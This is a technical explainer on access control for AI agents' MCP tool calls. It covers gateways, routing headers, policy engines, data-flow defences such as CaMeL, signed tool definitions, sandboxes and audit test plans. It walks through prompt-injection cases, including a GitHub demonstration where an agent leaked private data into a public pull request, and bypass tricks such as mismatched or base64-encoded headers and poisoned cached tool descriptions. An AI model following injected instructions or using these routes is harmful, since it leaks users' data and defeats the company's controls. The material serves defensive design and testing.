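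An application can enforce a tool list in ordinary code, which text in the conversation can't change. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes a conference demonstration he built with Microsoft's software for making agents. An orchestrating agent passes work to three specialists, for sales, finance and inventory, and all three use one MCP server with eight tools. A setting called `UseSpecificTools` gives the Sales agent four of the tools and the other two specialists two each, with no overlap. Copilot Studio enforces this setting, so the Finance agent can't call `get_inventory` even if it reads an injected instruction to do so.

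Gomez then looked in the server's source code for the check that would refuse `get_inventory` to a Finance credential. He found no authentication at all. The connector that Copilot Studio used to reach the server had none either, as its exported definition showed:

```text
"securityDefinitions": {},
"security": []
```

Copilot Studio had no credential to send, and the server wouldn't have checked one. Gomez's set-up notes describe exposing the server through a tunnel that allowed anonymous access. While the tunnel was open, anyone with the address could call all eight tools.

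He writes that he mistook a tool list for an access control. He doesn't consider this a defect in Copilot Studio, which worked as documented. He now asks of any such grant, "who enforces this when the caller is not the agent?" An auditor who looked only at the agents' settings would have found all three properly restricted.

The refund rule would have the same weakness if it ran in the support application. The application can identify Alice from her sign-in and compare the amount with her limit. But if Bob connects a different MCP client to the customer-records server and signs in as himself, the application's code never runs. The company would also have to repeat the rule in every application that uses the server and keep the copies consistent. The application is still the best place for rules that depend on the conversation, such as the per-task policies that Progent generates.

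A tool list also cannot restrict access more finely than the tools on it allow. Gomez considered moving to Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which offers seven general-purpose tools for working with data. One of them, `read_records`, can read every kind of record that the operator has exposed, so granting it to the Finance agent would give that agent access to the inventory too. The operator could restore the distinction either by setting role-based rules for each kind of record and each field, which apply to all the tools, or by turning a stored database procedure into a separate named tool. Both methods put the restriction on the server, but Gomez had not yet rebuilt his demonstration that way.

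### Hiding a tool or refusing a call

A gateway can apply the refund rule to every agent that connects through it. It can leave `create_refund` off the tool list that Bob's agent receives and refuse the call if his agent makes it anyway.

*Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) compares two products that run the check in different places. Baran writes for Cerbos, which sells the policy engine that both products use in his examples. Agentgateway sends the details of each tool call to the policy engine. If the engine denies the call, agentgateway returns a 403 and doesn't pass the call to the tool server. The check can't change the request in this setup. LiteLLM is a proxy that applications use to reach models. It can remove forbidden tools from a request before the model reads it, and it also checks tool calls.

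Hiding a tool keeps the model from wasting steps on calls that would fail. But a client can still call a hidden tool by name, and only a check on the call itself stops that. The same is true of the shortened list in OpenFGA's example.

Refusing a call also leaves evidence of the attempt. If an attacker injects an instruction to call `export_customers` and the model doesn't have that tool, it may never attempt the call, leaving no record in the gateway's log. Baran recommends logging every tool that the proxy removes, partly because the application otherwise gets a normal reply and may have no indication that anything is missing.

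### Routing headers

Before July 2026, a gateway had to parse the body of an MCP request to find out which tool it called. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) proposed copying this information into HTTP headers, which load balancers and firewalls already know how to handle. The July revision requires clients to send the method and the tool's name this way. A server can also mark individual arguments for copying. If the company marked the refund amount and expressed it in cents, the headers of Alice's request would include:

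```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ALICES-ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund
Mcp-Param-Amount: 12000
```

The gateway can now limit refunds to 200 dollars without parsing JSON, although it still has to decrypt the connection to read the headers. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer organisation to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute. He says teams mostly didn't write such rules before, because enforcing them required inspecting the request body.

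The amount is in cents because Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) permits only strings, integers and true-or-false values in these headers. If a developer marks a `number` argument for one of these headers, clients must drop the whole tool from their list, so the support agent would lose `create_refund`.

Suppose a modified client sends `get_order` in the header and `create_refund` in the body. A gateway that reads only the header treats the request as a look-up and forwards it. The tool server acts on the body, so the specification requires it to compare the two and reject a mismatch with status 400 and the error code -32020. The server must also reject a request that has an amount in the body but no header for it. A gateway rule based on headers therefore depends on the server behind it making these checks, so the company should test each server for them.

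Earlier revisions of MCP don't require the comparison. The specification advises gateways that rely on these headers to refuse requests with an older version number or none. Körbächer suggests instead sending such requests to a check that reads the body. In his sample configuration, the version check applies only to requests with a European region in the header, and all others go to a default route without that check. If the company copied this pattern for its refund limit, a client could avoid the gateway's check by leaving out the amount header.

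Encoded names are another way past a careless rule. Clients must encode header values that contain characters outside plain ASCII, and Körbächer warns that a rule about São Paulo will silently fail to match unless the gateway decodes the value first. A hostile client could also encode an ordinary name. It could send `export_customers` as:

```http
Mcp-Name: =?base64?ZXhwb3J0X2N1c3RvbWVycw==?=
```

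The server decodes the name in the header before comparing it with the body, so it would find a match and might run the export. A gateway that blocks `export_customers` by name would miss this request unless it also decoded the header, but one that allows only the three approved names would refuse it.

### Cached tool lists

The July revision also lets clients and gateways reuse a tool list instead of requesting it each time. The server sends each list with a lifetime in milliseconds (`ttlMs`) and a `cacheScope` of `public` or `private`. Anyone may receive a stored copy of a public list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires gateways to keep private lists separate for each access token.

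If the customer-records server filters its tool list by employee, Alice's list contains `create_refund` and Bob's doesn't. If a developer marks these lists public by mistake, the gateway may give Alice's list to Bob's agent, which will try to make refunds, or give Bob's list to Alice's agent, which won't see the refund tool. Neither error changes who may issue a refund if the server checks each call, and the specification forbids servers from relying on `cacheScope` to prevent access. A private list can also go out of date. If its lifetime is five minutes and Alice loses her refund rights, her agent may keep offering the tool for up to five minutes, but the server will refuse the call.

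A tampered list can do more harm if it is public. Tool descriptions influence what the model does, so an altered description in a shared cache becomes a prompt injection that, as Körbächer points out, reaches every client until the list expires. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python SDK avoids this by default because it marks every result private with a lifetime of zero, so a developer has to choose to share a list.

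### AWS's gateway design

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that makes the system-level decision and also checks individual calls. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends using the gateway as the OAuth resource server. The gateway accepts only tokens that come from approved clients and have approved audiences. It then evaluates Cedar policies for every tool call and denies any call that no policy permits. A policy can use the token's claims, the tool's arguments and circumstances such as the time of day.

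For tools that change something, a separate workflow can pause the call until a person approves it or a time limit passes. The operator can first run the policies in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records each decision without enforcing it. This helps the operator find mistakes in a policy, but an auditor has to confirm that someone later switched enforcement on.

Such a policy could enforce the agent's 200-dollar limit, and Alice's limit if the token included it. But neither the token nor the call's arguments include the amount the company has already refunded on the order. Unless the company supplied that amount separately, the gateway would allow both 150-dollar refunds on order 1204.

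AWS warns against losing the user's identity on the way to the system behind the gateway, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions. But the outbound credentials listed in its guidance (AWS roles, API keys and tokens from the client credentials grant) identify a program, not the user. A company that uses them has to pass the user's identity separately, and the receiving system has to trust the gateway to report it correctly.

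### The case for each side

A central gateway is most useful for servers that the company can't change. Many companies run tool servers written by vendors or volunteers, and Huang and colleagues judged nearly half of the servers they examined to be insecure. A gateway can add a check in front of a server like Gomez's, which had none. The company writes each limit once, it applies to every agent behind the gateway, and an investigator has one log to read.

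A rule at the gateway works only if every request to the server goes through the gateway. If Bob can reach the customer-records server directly from his laptop, the rule doesn't apply to him. The company therefore has to block direct connections or make the server accept only requests from the gateway.

Gateway rules also depend on details that other teams control. If the server's developers rename `amount` to `refund_amount`, a rule that denies amounts over 200 dollars may have no value to compare and allow the call. Baran recommends denying any call with a missing value. Renaming the field would then block all refunds until someone updates the rule, which is inconvenient but safer. He also notes that agentgateway reads each request's body only up to a size limit before requesting a decision, so the company should check that limit against its largest requests.

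A gateway can also interfere with authorisation. Körbächer warns that if it removes the `WWW-Authenticate` header from a 403 reply, the client can't learn which scope to request, and step-up stops working. If the gateway caches a token's validity for 60 seconds, a revoked token may keep working for that long.

A check in the customer-records server applies to every call to its tools, from any client and by any route. The server also has the records of the order, its earlier refunds and the support case, which a gateway lacks unless it can use the same database. But each server's developers have to write the check and keep it current. With thirty servers, the company may end up with thirty versions of the rule and thirty log formats.

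The company can check authorisation in more than one place. Baran cites guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, that calls for authorisation at every step and at the final tool or data system, rather than only at the first gateway. For refunds, the check at the server is essential because nothing else in the company's own software has the running total. A gateway check can stop obvious violations before they reach that server, and can cover the other servers too.

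### Limits in the payment service

The payment service is the last place that can stop a bad refund, and it can do so even if the customer-records server has a fault. The limits it can enforce depend on the credential it receives. Even with token exchange, it can reliably enforce only Alice's limit, not the agent's.

A simpler protection is a cap on the server's credential, if the payment service offers one. Since no employee may refund more than 500 dollars, the company could have the service reject any larger refund made with that credential. The cap wouldn't stop Bob from getting a 50-dollar refund through a faulty server, but it would stop a refund of 4,000 dollars. It needs little maintenance because it changes only when the highest employee limit does. Anyone with another payment credential that has a higher cap can bypass it.

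### One policy engine behind several checks

If the gateway and the customer-records server each contain their own copy of the refund rule, the copies may come to disagree. Both can instead ask a shared policy engine, so that the company changes Alice's limit in one place. The gateway and the server still have to enforce the answers they get, and they can test different parts of the rule:

| Condition | Gateway | Customer-records server |
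|---|---|---|
| Alice may call `create_refund` | Yes | Yes |
| This amount is within her limit and the agent's | Yes | Yes |
| The order belongs to a case assigned to her | Yes, if the engine stores assignments | Yes |
| The total refunded on the order is within the limits | No | Yes, and it reserves the amount |

The gateway would refuse a 4,000-dollar refund before it reached the server. It would let both 150-dollar refunds through, and the server would refuse the second. The policy therefore needs a preliminary check that the gateway can request without the running total, and a full check for the server.

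Policy engines have traditionally used their own request formats, so changing the engine meant changing every program that used it. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, defines a common format. The program sends the engine a subject, an action, a resource and some context, and the engine returns allow or deny. The rules can stay in Cedar, OpenFGA or another system, as long as the engine or an adapter accepts AuthZEN requests.

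A gateway also needs to know which parts of a tool call go where in the AuthZEN request. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, describe a companion format in which a tool's input schema includes a mapping. For refunds, following their example, it might be:

```json
{
  "evaluation": {
    "subject":  { "type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub" },
    "action":   { "name": "$tool.name" },
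    "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "$params.order_id" },
    "context":  { "agent": "$token.?client_id",
                  "amount": "$params.amount" }
  }
}
```

For the kettle refund, the gateway would check whether Alice may perform `create_refund` on order 1182, with the support agent and the amount as context. The customer-records server could use the same mapping and add the amount already refunded. The token supplies both identities, so the model can't alter them. But a dishonest server operator could publish a mapping that gives the engine the wrong amount, so the company should review the mappings of servers it doesn't run.

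AuthZEN's basic request format is final. Members approved it by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). The MCP mapping was still a draft when Tulshibagwale and Olivier, who chair the working group, described it at the end of July 2026, and it has two more rounds of approval to pass. A company can reasonably build on the basic format now but should expect to revise anything that depends on the mapping.

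A second draft deals with calls that need approval. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) gave the example of an agent that attempts a vendor payment above a limit. The policy engine returns a response that the payment needs approval, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request. After a manager approves it, the engine evaluates the policy again before the payment can go ahead, because the limit or the manager's authority may have changed while the agent was waiting.

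If the shared engine goes down, neither the gateway nor the server can check refunds, so both should refuse them. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, as Baran describes it, operators of highly capable agents should also plan for such a failure, for example by arranging to halt the agent or return the work to people. The company could have Alice issue urgent refunds directly in the payment service, which would still need to enforce her 500-dollar limit.

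## Harm from calls that are each permitted

The refund rule can refuse the second of two 150-dollar refunds because the server keeps a running total, but the server doesn't record where information came from. Suppose the company also lets the support agent use `email_customer`, and a hostile complaint makes the agent look up another customer's record and email it to the person who complained. Alice may read the record and email that person, so a server that judges each call separately would allow both. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises permission lists and approval prompts for the same weakness, since an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in a later one.

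### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration of this problem with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with the code repositories in a user's account. The user had a public repository, where anyone on GitHub can report a problem, and several private ones. Playing the attacker, the researchers filed a report in the public repository that contained instructions for an AI agent. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open reports. The agent did three things:

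1. It read the reports in the public repository.
2. It read the user's private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository and included private information in it.

Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The attack didn't use a bug in the server. *Attack via GitHub MCP server* (heise online) explains that the server works with the user's account, so the agent can reach whatever the user can. This one approved server supplied all three parts of what Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

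This was a single demonstration on repositories set up for the purpose, so it gives no success rate, and the model used is now more than a year old. Invariant Labs also sells a product that enforces one of the remedies it recommends. A newer model might resist the attack better, but the permissions would be the same, so the server would still accept those calls if the model attempted them.

### What each control would have stopped

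| Control | Effect on the attack | Ordinary work that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved servers | None | None |
| Token limited to the public repository | Stops the private read | Work on private repositories |
| Per-tool rule that follows the user's own rights | None | None |
| Ban on pull requests by the agent | Stops publication by this route | Proposing any change |
| One repository per session | Stops the private read | Tasks that need two repositories |
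| No private data in public repositories | Stops publication | Publishing private content on purpose |

Server-level control alone would not have prevented the harm, because the user had approved GitHub's server. A narrower token would have helped. Invariant Labs recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. A user who moves between projects all day would have to keep changing tokens or give the agent a broad one.

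Per-tool authorisation would have allowed all three kinds of call, since the user may read both repositories and open pull requests. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and a user who read the text of the pull request might have noticed the salary. But many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

Invariant Labs' rule compares the repository and owner named in each pair of calls and raises a violation if they differ. The agent's first call was to the public repository, so the rule would have blocked the private read. It would also block a legitimate request to compare two projects. The rule covers only the GitHub operations it lists, so an agent that read a private repository could still send its contents through a separate email server. Because MCP no longer has sessions, the host or a gateway would have to work out which calls belong to the same conversation.

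A data-flow rule would let the agent read both repositories but stop private content from entering the public one. But GitHub's server receives the pull request as plain text, with no record of where it came from. Searching the text for copied passages would miss a salary the model wrote out in words. The host could treat everything the model writes after reading a private file as private, but then the agent couldn't publish anything for the rest of the conversation.

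### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to track the origin of individual values. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Willison's dual-model pattern. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program. A second model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and keeps tool results in variables, whose contents the planning model doesn't see.

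For the request in the GitHub demonstration, the program might be:

```python
reports = list_issues(repo="public-repo")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these reports", reports)
show_user(summary)
```

Separating planning from reading the report would have been enough on its own to stop the attack. The planning model finishes writing the program before the agent reads the hostile report, and the program contains no call that reads a private repository. The report can still distort the summary.

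It wouldn't be enough if the user asked the agent to find the cause of a public bug in a private repository and post an explanation. The program for that request has to read private files and write to a public page, and hostile text could lead the second model to put a secret in the explanation. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the labels record a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns allow or deny. The explanation comes partly from files that only the user may read, so a policy can block the public post. It would also block a harmless explanation, because it checks the labels rather than the content.

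Untrusted data can still determine which of a program's existing branches runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without its policies. In one task, the agent was told to read a file and follow its instructions, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. An attacker could then select any tool through the file's contents, and two attacks succeeded this way.

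### Results on AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers considered this outside what the system is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and the benchmark's text-matching test counted the quotation as a successful attack.

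The drawback looks larger in a later test. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own agent, RANDORI, three times on each of the 16 tasks in AgentDojo's banking suite. The table gives the results for the two models they used with both systems. The last column combines the models and counts only completed runs.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
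|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

In tests by Garby and colleagues, turning on CaMeL's policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Some tasks require what the policies forbid, such as letting the contents of a file determine a payment. The test used only 16 tasks, and CaMeL is a rival to the researchers' own system. But they also cite a similar drop for TypeGuard, a separate system, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

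RANDORI completes more tasks because its planning model can endorse a piece of untrusted data in advance, for example by stating that a particular file may determine a payment. With a third model included, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both through a payment file that the attacker had altered. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked that attack but completed only 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, down from 31. Data-flow control can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file, so someone has to decide whether to trust the file.

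Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models without any data-flow policies, in systems where one agent passes work to others. On 112 tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Separating the plan from the data therefore reduces task success even before anyone adds policies. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to handle results it never receives.

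On Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though the researchers caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks designed for it. For a company that uses a current model, CaMeL had a clear drawback and little measurable benefit in these tests. Its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which is a better reason to use it.

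### Where the labels get lost

That protection works only while the labels stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The first agent got the data from the second and put the summary into an instruction for the third. The third agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted user request, including hostile text from the database, and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

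Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. No attack succeeded against it in their tests, but it lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. The company would need something similar if its support agent passed work to a billing agent.

Labels can also go missing inside one program. Garby and colleagues describe a classic example that works roughly like this:

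```python
rich = True
check = True
if balance > threshold:
    check = False
if check:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "The balance is high")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, `check` becomes false and secret, so the program skips the line that would change `rich`. As a result, `rich` keeps its public label, and the email goes out. An attacker would struggle to get the planning model to write this program, because that model doesn't read untrusted text. But the example shows that a correct policy can still receive the wrong label.

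### Other designs from 2026

In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) record prompts, tool calls and results in database tables, and treat each proposed call as a new row. A rule can then require a value to come from a particular record. For example, the invented company could require the address in `email_customer` to come from the same customer record as the information in the message. If a call breaks a rule, the agent receives an explanation and a list of acceptable sources, and its next attempt must pass the same check.

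On AgentDyn, a harder extension of AgentDojo, this approach completed 61% of tasks with the model Qwen3 235B, and no attacks succeeded. The nine other defences either let many attacks through or, like CaMeL and Progent, completed far fewer tasks. Giving the agent a specific explanation raised task success by 6.5%, whereas a generic refusal reduced it by 10.5% and stopping the agent at its first violation reduced it by 36.2%.

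These results depend on good rules for each task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules using the researchers' hand-corrected examples from the same benchmark. Some rules relied on a language model to judge whether a text contained instructions. Attack success also doesn't always fall to zero. Summers and colleagues report that it fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14% across four benchmarks and five models.

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, checks an agent's code before running it. The agent writes programs in Scala, and TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper. The compiler rejects any program that could pass the wrapped data to a file, the network or the agent's own conversation without permission. No secrets leaked in 131 trials with each of two models. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. TACIT also blocked all but one of the injections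 in AgentDojo, with task completion comparable to CaMeL's. Someone still has to specify which data is secret, and in the trials the secrets were all in one marked directory.

CaMeL trusts the tool descriptions its planning model reads, so a malicious description could affect the plan. *PACE* (2026) addresses this by checking the origin of the data behind the last tool call before an external effect. It had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. However, its guarantees cover only the chains of data it represents.

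### Tool definitions that change after approval

A tool's description can change from harmless to malicious after the company approves the server. The token, the server's address and the tool's name may all stay the same, so the usual checks still pass. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. After users approve it, its operator alters the server so that the tool also searches their documents for financial information and uploads what it finds.

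Their proposed extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), works like this:

1. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, arguments, version and required permissions.
2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key.
3. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version and a hash of the definition.
4. If the version or the content later changes, the client asks the user to approve the tool again.

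This would catch a new instruction hidden in the description or an extra argument that collects data. It wouldn't necessarily catch the wallpaper tool, because the operator can change the program and keep sending the old signed definition. ETDI can include a hash of the server's interface specification, but a program can start uploading documents without changing its interface.

Bhatt and colleagues assume that the client has the right public key, that nobody has stolen the provider's private key, and that the user and host application are honest. A dishonest provider can sign a malicious new version itself, so the last protection is the user reading the approval prompt. The researchers published code to show the design is feasible but don't report how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds. A company can get part of the benefit without ETDI by storing a hash of each definition it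 has reviewed and having its gateway block any tool whose definition no longer matches.

### Leases tied to the running program

In *ACLE-MCP*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to verify the program behind a tool's definition. A valid OAuth token shows that the client is allowed to use a server, but the server's operator may since have replaced the program, restored a vulnerable version or started forwarding calls to another company.

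In this design, a verifier checks signed evidence about the program before a risky call. A separate service then issues a lease, a short-lived permission that specifies the approved program, the caller, the tool and the limits on the tool's arguments. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. Low-risk reads can still use OAuth alone.

The researchers tested four kinds of ordinary task and six kinds of attack, ten times each. Neither OAuth alone nor checking the program only when the client connected stopped any of the attacks. The full design stopped all of them and allowed every ordinary task. The 95th-percentile delay for ordinary calls rose 25.7%, from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds, in a local simulation with a warm cache.

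When the gate accepted check results up to 50 milliseconds old, it stopped every simulated case in which the program changed between the check and the call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it stopped 60% of them, and with a limit of five seconds it stopped none. Those proportions depend on when the researchers introduced the change, but they show why a check at connection time gives little assurance about a refund an hour later.

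Ding and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, and simulated the program check and the proof of the caller's identity in the main tests. The results show that the checks work together as intended, but not how often such attacks happen or how the system would perform in production. The design also requires the server's operator to install a gate that no request can bypass, and everyone has to trust the verifier. The design doesn't address prompt injection. A verified program can still contain a harmful function that the reviewers missed, and it will carry out any harmful call that the lease allows.

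### Actions outside governed tools

All these controls work only if the agent's actions pass through them. An agent with a command shell and open network access can act without calling an MCP tool server. If the support agent's host had a shell and a payment credential in a configuration file, the agent could contact the payment service directly. The customer-records server would never receive the request, so its refund rule wouldn't run. The agent could also upload a file of customer data with an ordinary network command.

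Treating the shell as another tool helps very little, because permission to use it covers almost anything the computer can do. A list of allowed commands is better, but some commands can start others. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT's guarantee does not cover commands run outside it, so only the list restricts those commands. They recommend allowing a few safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox for sensitive work. But `sbt` is a build tool that runs code from the project's own files, so an agent that can edit those files can make it do much more than build the project.

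A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. The company can limit the agent's sandbox to the files needed for the current task, keep credentials outside it, and have a separate part of the host attach the token to approved tool calls. These limits apply whatever command the model writes.

Network limits are necessary because the agent may have legitimate access to data that must not leave the company. The safest starting point is to block all outgoing connections except those to the approved model and the gateway for tool servers. The block must also cover DNS look-ups, since a program can hide data in the names it looks up. If the agent needs to install software, the company can provide an internal copy of the packages instead of allowing internet access.

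A sandbox can't replace the other two levels of control, because it has to let the agent reach the customer-records server and doesn't check what the agent asks for there. A sandbox that allowed connections to GitHub would also have let the agent leak the private information in the public pull request.

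## Testing and auditing the controls

A setting can look correct but restrict nothing, as Gomez found when he checked his three carefully limited agents. A reviewer therefore needs to compare the agent's permissions with its job, then send calls that should fail and confirm that they do.

### Permissions granted and permissions needed

Before deployment, the reviewer can list everything the agent is able to do and, separately, what its job requires. For the support agent, with all twelve tools on one server, the comparison might look like this:

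| Permission | Granted | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Customer records, parcel tracking | Customer records |
| Scopes | `orders:read`, `refunds:create`, `customers:export` | `orders:read`, `refunds:create` |
| Tools | 12 | 3 |
| Tool server's payment credential | Refunds of any size | Refunds of up to 500 dollars |

The "granted" column has to come from settings and source code, because a server may still run tools that it leaves out of its `tools/list` reply.

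The "needed" column is harder to fill in. Watching the agent in a trial helps, but a short trial misses rare tasks, and the model may call tools it doesn't need.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. The reviewer should therefore check the agent's combined permissions across servers as well as the permissions on each server.

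### What mcp-sec-audit finds

A tool's name and description may reveal little about what its code can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) introduces mcp-sec-audit, a program that checks MCP servers for risky capabilities before a company deploys them.

The static analysis in mcp-sec-audit searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest what a server can do. For example, `subprocess.run` starts another program, so mcp-sec-audit records it as command execution. The dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container and sends it calls with hostile arguments, such as shell commands. A monitor in the operating system records which commands, files and network connections the server uses. mcp-sec-audit then combines its findings into a risk score and suggests precautions, such as giving the server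 read-only access to a folder.

The researchers tested it on a malicious tool they had written, on a set of poisoned tools called MCPTox, and on nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| Test | Static analysis | Dynamic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious tool | Found all 3 types of capability | Not reported |
| 491 MCPTox samples | Detected 367 (74.7%) | Not reported |
| 2 vulnerable Python servers | Detected 2 | Detected 2 |
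| 7 vulnerable JavaScript servers | Detected 0 | Detected 7 |

The paper also claims a 100% detection rate on MCPTox, but that rate covers only samples containing the indicators the program searches for, so the 74.7% figure is more useful.

The perfect score for dynamic analysis is weak evidence too. The researchers included no harmless servers in that test, so a program that flagged every server would have scored just as well, and they report no false-positive rate. Five of the seven JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7, despite having different faults, so the score may partly reflect something common to running any JavaScript server in the container.

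Huang, Huang and Milani Fard suggest making an automated build fail when the risk level is critical. None of their reported results reached that level, so a build with this setting would have accepted every malicious or vulnerable example they tested.

The paper acknowledges that the static analysis can't read JavaScript or TypeScript code and may miss disguised code. The dynamic analysis needs Linux and some manual preparation. A more important limit for access control is that the program detects what code can do, but the reviewer still has to decide what the job needs. For example, `get_customer` and `export_customers` might both just read a database, so their code could look equally risky. The program also doesn't test whether the server refuses Bob.

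### Seventy-two calls

The reviewer can test this with a script that sends calls in place of the model. The script acts as three callers: the support agent working for Alice, the same agent working for Bob, and an agent that the company hasn't listed, signed in as Alice. Testing each caller with all twelve tools makes 36 cases.

| Caller | `get_customer`, `get_order` | `create_refund`, 120 dollars | Other nine tools |
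|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent for Alice | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Support agent for Bob | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unlisted agent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Of the 36 test cases, five should succeed and 31 should fail. The tester then sends all 36 directly to the customer-records server, bypassing the gateway, and expects the same decisions.

If the company blocks direct connections, a call from Bob's laptop should fail to connect. That failure doesn't test the server's own rule, so the tester has to send the 36 direct calls from a machine exempt from the block.

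A refusal is only informative if the call would otherwise have worked. If the tester misspells `export_customers`, the server will return an "unknown tool" error, which looks like a refusal. The tester should therefore start by making all twelve calls from a test account that is allowed to use every tool, on a copy of the system with invented customers.

Each test should satisfy every check except the one it targets. Bob's refund should be for an order in a case assigned to him, and his test token should include `refunds:create`. Otherwise the server may refuse the call for another reason, and the tester would not notice a missing limit. To test the system-level control, the unlisted agent should request a token, and the authorisation server should refuse. The tester then needs a specially issued token for that agent to check whether the gateway and the server would refuse it if the authorisation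 server issued one by mistake.

The remaining tests vary the arguments, the token or the state of the system. The support agent makes each call for Alice unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refund of 199.99 dollars | Allow |
| Refund of 200.00 dollars | Allow |
| Refund of 200.01 dollars | Refuse, as a tool error |
| Refund on another customer's order, outside Alice's cases | Refuse, as a tool error |
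| Two refunds of 150 dollars on one order, sent together | Allow one, refuse the other |
| Refund of 150 dollars with an approval for 120 | Refuse |
| Expired token | 401 |
| Token for the payroll server | 401 |
| Token without `refunds:create` | 403, `insufficient_scope` |
| `get_order` in the header, `create_refund` in the body | 400 |
| Refund for Bob straight after one for Alice, on the same connection | Refuse |
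| Any refund while the database of limits is down | Refuse |

Each of the three refunds around 200 dollars needs a new order worth more than that, because the server counts earlier refunds. The call for Bob comes straight after Alice's to detect servers that authorise once and reuse the result, as some did in the caller-identity study.

The script has to read the body of each reply. When a call breaks a business rule, the tool result in the Model Context Protocol format has `isError` set to true, but it usually arrives with a successful HTTP status. A script that checks only status codes would therefore record the 200.01-dollar refund as successful.

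The tester should also check the records and the payment service after each refusal, since a faulty server might pay the refund and then return an error. After the 403, the tester should request the missing scope from the authorisation server as Bob and confirm that the server refuses the request.

### Covering a rule and sampling a prompt

The refund rule always gives the same result for the same inputs, and it has only a few conditions, so a tester can cover them all by making each one fail while the others hold. If the code compares the total with the limit in only one place, tests at 199.99, 200.00 and 200.01 dollars are enough to show that the comparison is right.

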